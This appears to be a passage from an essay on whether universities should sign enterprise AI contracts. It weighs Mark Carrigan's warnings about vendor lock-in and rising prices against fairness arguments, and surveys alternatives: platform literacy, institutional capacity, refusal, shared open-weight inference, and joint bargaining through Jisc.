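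The best case for these contracts is fairness. Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, makes this argument in its *Future Jobs Roadmap* (2026). The share of students who say their university provides AI tools rose from 9% to 38% in two years, but access is still uneven, and Universities UK warns of a gap between students who can get the latest tools and those who can't. It wants all undergraduates to have access to AI tools through affordable agreements, which it would help to arrange with Jisc, the sector's technology body. It also wants an "AI trailblazer" among the teaching staff on every course. UC similarly defends its own deal as a way to help students regardless of what they can afford.

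In *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, Carrigan (2026) calls this case reasonable in its own terms but disputes those terms. He asks whether there is any evidence that cost prevents students from getting hands-on experience of AI. He thinks nearly all students can use some model, but some pay for unrestricted access to the best ones while others use free versions. If universities promise everyone unrestricted access, and prices change as he and Richard Whittle, of the University of Salford, expect, the bill could overwhelm their IT budgets. Universities would then have to ask what else they could have done with the money.

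Carrigan also objects that access gives students an opportunity to become "AI-ready", but they need a lot of careful teaching to get there, which is barely covered in the passage he quotes from the roadmap. He fears that buying a product will draw money and energy away from that teaching and divide staff and students further. The CSU figures give his objection some support, since over half of the accounts were still unused after more than a year of free access.

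I find Carrigan more convincing on teaching than on fairness. A student who runs out of free messages the night before a deadline is at a disadvantage to a classmate who can afford unlimited use, whether one calls this a difference in access or in rates of access. Carrigan admits that the problem is real but "more subtle" than the roadmap suggests. A university could respond without buying the best model for everybody, for instance by paying for subscriptions for students who can't afford them.

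The two sides agree that price matters. Two days before Carrigan's post, a UK-wide statement from the education and research sectors called on AI companies to be more open about costs and said that universities should be able to adapt to new technology without extra fees, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026). Jisc may well get a better price by negotiating for many universities at once. But vendors already know that Universities UK wants AI for every undergraduate, which weakens Jisc's position because it can't threaten to buy from none of them.

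## What universities could do instead

Carrigan's proposals have shifted from replacing vendors towards more ambitious changes to universities themselves. In 2019 he hoped that academics would build their own platforms. By 2026 he was asking universities to reorganise so that they could cope with whatever vendors did next.

### Platforms that academics run

In his 2019 essay, Carrigan took inspiration from platform cooperativism, the movement to build platforms that their users own or govern. He mentions projects in transport, photography and time-banking (in which people exchange hours of help instead of money), some backed by trade unions or city governments. They keep the useful part of a platform, bringing people together for a purpose, but reject the idea that somebody should take the resulting data for private gain.

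His example from higher education is Humanities Commons, a site where scholars discuss, share and store research and teaching materials. Its declared purpose ruled out "generating profits from users' intellectual and personal data". The Modern Language Association, a scholarly society, developed it with money from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, so it is a cooperative only in a loose sense. Barnes's question about who would fund public sociology outside the university applies to software too. Brazil's Lattes Platform has already run into trouble because its public owner is short of money.

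Carrigan also uses "platform" in the older sense of a position to speak from. *Discover Society*, the magazine that published his essay, ran WordPress on a private server and used Twitter to reach readers. He and Fatsis discuss scholar-run platforms again in chapter 7 of their 2021 book. Such projects are cheap, and a few academics can start one without asking their university. But a magazine that relied on Twitter to reach readers was still exposed to Twitter's decline.

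### Understanding the platform

The 2021 book also argues for platform literacy, which means understanding a platform's design, its owner's aims and its effect on what users do. A digitally literate academic knows how to post about a new paper, while one with platform literacy also knows why the software showed the post to so few people and who gains from that.

In February 2025, Carrigan gave a webinar on generative AI with J.J. Sylvia of Fitchburg State University. According to Aarhus University's summary, *Generative AI and the Next Phase of the Platform University* (2025), universities need platform literacy so that staff and students can judge what AI can do as it improves, and they must also address unequal access to premium AI services. The summary doesn't separate the two speakers' claims, so the point about access may be Sylvia's.

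Universities could start teaching platform literacy for chatbots with a seminar in which students put the same question to a free model and a paid one, compare the answers, and read the company's terms to work out what it gains from each kind of user. This doesn't require a campus-wide licence, but it also gives participants little power over what the university buys. Lecturers who understand lock-in still have to use the system their university chose, so the people who negotiate the contracts need this literacy most.

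### Building capacity

Downes lists the 2026 book's recommendations for what universities should build: learning networks, forums for discussion, distributed governance, professional development, learning designers who are ready for LLMs, and the means to deploy the technology. Carrigan wants them to "keep building institutional capacity while the ground shifts beneath our feet", and to connect training with the networks academics already form around a discipline or a problem.

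In a hypothetical case, a history lecturer finds that an AI agent can complete her online quiz. She tells a network of historians, and two of them have the same problem. A learning designer, who helps lecturers plan their courses, tests several models on the quiz and suggests replacing it with a ten-minute oral exam. Students in the discussion forum object that this is hard on anxious speakers, so the lecturer lets them bring notes. Her department has the authority to approve the change that term. It also warns the central teaching office about the problem, and the office alerts other faculties. Without these arrangements, the lecturer would have to write to a committee and wait for a decision.

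Carrigan stresses discussion because he regards AI in assessment as a "wicked problem", one with only better or worse options. He told colleagues at Manchester that no classification system would return them to the time before ChatGPT. The education researcher Neil Selwyn interviewed him about the book in November for the Education Technology Society episode *The AI crisis in universities*. The episode notes describe many of the problems as a crisis in trust. If that is right, a rule that staff and students worked out together is more likely to work than one sent to them by email.

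I think the programme would also weaken vendor lock-in. Staff who have learned to design a good assessment can do so whichever model their students use, and learning designers can help rebuild assistants when a university switches vendors. But designers need salaries, and lecturers need time to take part in a network. The universities most exposed to their vendors may be the least able to pay for either.

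### Faster in 2023, slower in 2026

In *Are universities too slow to cope with Generative AI?* (2023), Carrigan argued that universities couldn't avoid engaging with the technology and had to find faster ways of responding. Carrigan appears to have changed position by October 2026, when he called AI integration a long-term process that nobody can rush by "buying a product off a shelf".

Carrigan's 2023 complaint, however, was that universities wrote their policies too slowly and too far from the classroom. For example, a university might tell lecturers to set creative assignments without allowing for the arrival of image and video generators. He wanted a way to collect problems from across the university and act on them sooner than the usual committees could. He also wanted academics to learn in groups working on real problems, so that they wouldn't each have to cope alone. He didn't ask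 universities to buy anything, and he warned that treating ChatGPT as normal "builds platform capitalism into the core operations of the contemporary university".

In 2023, Carrigan's main worry was that universities would support OpenAI's business model by helping it refine its system. In the later *How will universities ration internal access to LLMs?*, he worries mostly about price. He believes AI labs are selling access at a loss, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their products to US government agencies for $1 per agency.

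A university can engage with AI without a long commitment. In July 2026, Times Higher Education reported that Liverpool was running a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot until November and testing other models. Liverpool can learn from its trial without having to buy anything afterwards, whereas Oxford has a five-year partnership with OpenAI.

Even so, the two decisions aren't fully separate. In his post on rationing, Carrigan writes that if a university gave up enterprise AI and let staff and students choose their own tools, it would save a lot of money but lose the chance to work on culture and integrity. It would also still have to worry about where its information was going. So he accepts that a contract can help a university to engage.

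A university that gives everyone a chatbot still needs to be able to leave its vendor easily. In *Why AI vendors are targeting public institutions*, Carrigan endorses Richard Whittle's advice that public bodies negotiate strong exit provisions, test their budgets against the true cost of AI, and have value for money checked by people independent of the politics behind the purchase. Whittle also wants them to invest in the skills they would need to switch providers.

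### Copilot at Manchester

One could object that Carrigan helps to create the dependence he criticises. *Generative AI for Academics* (2024) is a practical guide to using these systems in scholarly work. Its description on Hoopla, a digital lending service, includes a caution against over-reliance. According to the same description, buyers also get temporary access to a "custom GPT", an assistant that runs inside ChatGPT and that users would have to rebuild if they left OpenAI.

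Carrigan can fairly answer that he has never opposed using AI. In 2024 he asked for clear professional norms, and a practical guide is one way to spread them. I find the guide harder to reconcile with his 2023 post, because a handbook for the individual academic is close to the solitary learning he wanted universities to move away from. The 2026 book, which is about organisations, fits that post better.

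The objection is more pointed because he is an associate dean for digital education at Manchester, which has one of the largest AI agreements in Britain. In January 2026 the university announced full Microsoft 365 Copilot access for 65,000 staff and students. The University of Manchester's *A sector first; our new collaboration with Microsoft* (2026) calls this a world first.

All staff had access to Copilot by July. Times Higher Education reported that students would follow in the new academic year, and ITPro's *Manchester University* gave the end of 2026 as the expected finish for the whole rollout. The University of Manchester's own *Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* is less definite, referring to "any future student rollout" and describing a summer study of the most responsible way to introduce Copilot to students.

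Carrigan doesn't seem to have commented publicly on his own employer's deal by name, but his criticism covers it. In the passage he endorses, Whittle lists Manchester's universities among the public institutions that vendors find highly attractive, and warns of disruption when subsidised prices end. In October, Carrigan also disputed the same argument about fairness that Manchester's leaders had made in January, when a vice-president said that every student "deserves access to the best AI tools". There is no sign that he helped to negotiate the deal, and he may well have objected internally. But he has not so far said whether the contract meets Whittle's conditions, though he is better placed than most critics to do so.

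Manchester has done some of what his book recommends. It set up a student advisory group and, according to the University of Manchester's *Our M365 Copilot rollout journey so far* (2026), held more than 50 learning sessions with over 11,700 attendees in total. If each session lasted an hour, staff spent 11,700 hours in them, or about seven years of one person's work. Some of what they learned would carry over to another company's AI, but the rest applies only to Copilot and would no longer be useful if Manchester switched.

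### Refusing AI

Dan McQuillan, who teaches creative and social computing at Goldsmiths in London, rejects the idea that better contracts or habits could make AI acceptable. In his book *Resisting AI*, he writes that AI systems are "not simply tools that can be turned to good ends or bad", because they are infrastructures that already have their own momentum. According to Goldsmiths' page about the book, AI causes divisions that limit people's chances in life, and even suggests fascistic solutions to social problems. In *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, the writer Helen Beetham similarly asks whether there may be no middle ground on AI in teaching.

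Refusal is cheap, and it protects a university from depending on AI at all, including the loss of judgement that Lindebaum and Islam fear. Even a good procurement contract only protects the university from depending on a particular vendor.

Refusing AI would hurt students first. They would keep using it through private accounts, on whatever terms the companies set, and those who could pay would get more of it. A university that strictly followed McQuillan's advice would also have to give up AI's contribution to research. Custer (2026), in *Could Tech Sovereignty Free Higher Ed From Big Tech?*, describes an American university president torn between students' concerns about AI's environmental damage and its contribution to lifesaving cancer research.

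Carrigan doesn't seem to have answered McQuillan directly. The closest he comes is a 2023 warning that universities which ignore generative AI risk chaos in assessment and let down students whose future workplaces will use it everywhere. Yet he would apparently be content with a refusal that nobody had organised. He writes that the easiest way out of the pricing problem would be for staff and students not to take up enterprise AI, and he thinks this could happen because many are reluctant to trust what their university provides.

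Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, a professor at University College London, proposes a milder version of refusal. She told Times Higher Education that rolling AI out to a whole institution implies that everyone ought to use it, before anyone has shown that it suits each subject. She wants educators to have "the courage to pause". Her approach would let a cancer laboratory go ahead while a philosophy department waited, and I think it keeps much of the appeal of refusal with fewer drawbacks.

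### Running the models themselves

Another option is technological sovereignty, meaning more control over a university's own data, infrastructure and software. Custer sees it as a way for higher education to gain more say in where AI is going, but one with risks. A university-branded website isn't enough to provide that control. Yale's Clarity offers a chatbot under Yale's name, but Oxford Law Blogs describes it as running on an OpenAI model. Dartmouth hosts some models locally and licenses others.

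Nathan Schneider updates Carrigan's first remedy in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*. He proposes that universities own and govern the machines used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The universities would run a range of open-weight models on renewable energy, with default settings designed to support learning. A cooperative is imaginable because academics don't need to train their own model. Carl Boettiger already teaches a course this way, using models that a university consortium hosts, as he explains in *Open models*.

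Open-weight models are good enough for much university work. In July 2026, CUNY AI Lab's *Running on open weights* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a demanding programming test and came about seven points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus. The lab adds that no benchmark yet measures usefulness across everything a university does. Many tasks need a much less capable model. The EDU Ledger's *Why renting AI is higher ed's next costly mistake* gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about library hours and parking permits. Ben Swift of the Australian National University argues in *Moats are still shallow stakes are much higher* (2026) that the free release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the best American ones, is a reason to be wary of exclusive contracts.

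A downloaded model needs hardware, an interface, security and support before people can use it, and universities could share the cost of these through a consortium. If the fixed costs were £6 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, a university of 65,000 people would pay about £92 per person. Ten universities of that size sharing the costs would pay about £9 per person. They would have to agree on priorities and keep paying when budgets tightened.

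In his post on rationing, Carrigan suggests that universities could respond to rising prices by adapting open-weight models for the sector's own purposes, probably through a consortium because of the expense. He says this could be the best of both worlds. He doubts that technology will make AI cheap. He thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek kept its training costs down largely by using data from other firms' frontier models, and that the big labs will have to recover their huge investments even if each answer costs less to produce. That argument concerns what the labs will charge, and a university that has downloaded a model owes its maker nothing for the training, though it still relies on some company continuing to release new models for free.

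### Buying together

Most universities will probably keep buying from the large vendors for some time, and they would do better to bargain together, as Universities UK and Jisc propose. A whole country's universities might get a vendor to rewrite its contract, which a small college can't do alone. The universities would also have political support. Smith reports that education ministers at a UNESCO event in September called for AI systems that outsiders can audit, data that users can take elsewhere, and attention to the total cost of ownership. Jisc could write the audit and data requirements into its agreements, along with Whittle's exit provisions.

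If every university relies on one sector-wide agreement and the price then doubles, they will all face the increase at once, and none will have kept up an alternative that the others could copy. Jisc could reduce this risk by signing with several vendors and also paying for a shared open-weight service.

Carrigan hasn't said whether he would accept a sector agreement that met Whittle's conditions, though his support for Whittle suggests that he might. Carrigan expects vendors to switch from charging per person to charging for use once current contracts end, and any negotiator should plan for this. Universities would then have to ration AI, at first through guidance and later, he fears, by charging each department for what it uses. "An awful lot could flow from that, none of it good," he writes. It would also give managers a new number for comparing their staff.

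A fixed price per person for several years would protect universities from price rises, but Carrigan worries about contracts that long. Universities could instead seek a long price guarantee with a short commitment. California State University got both when it renewed with OpenAI, so Jisc can reasonably ask for the same.
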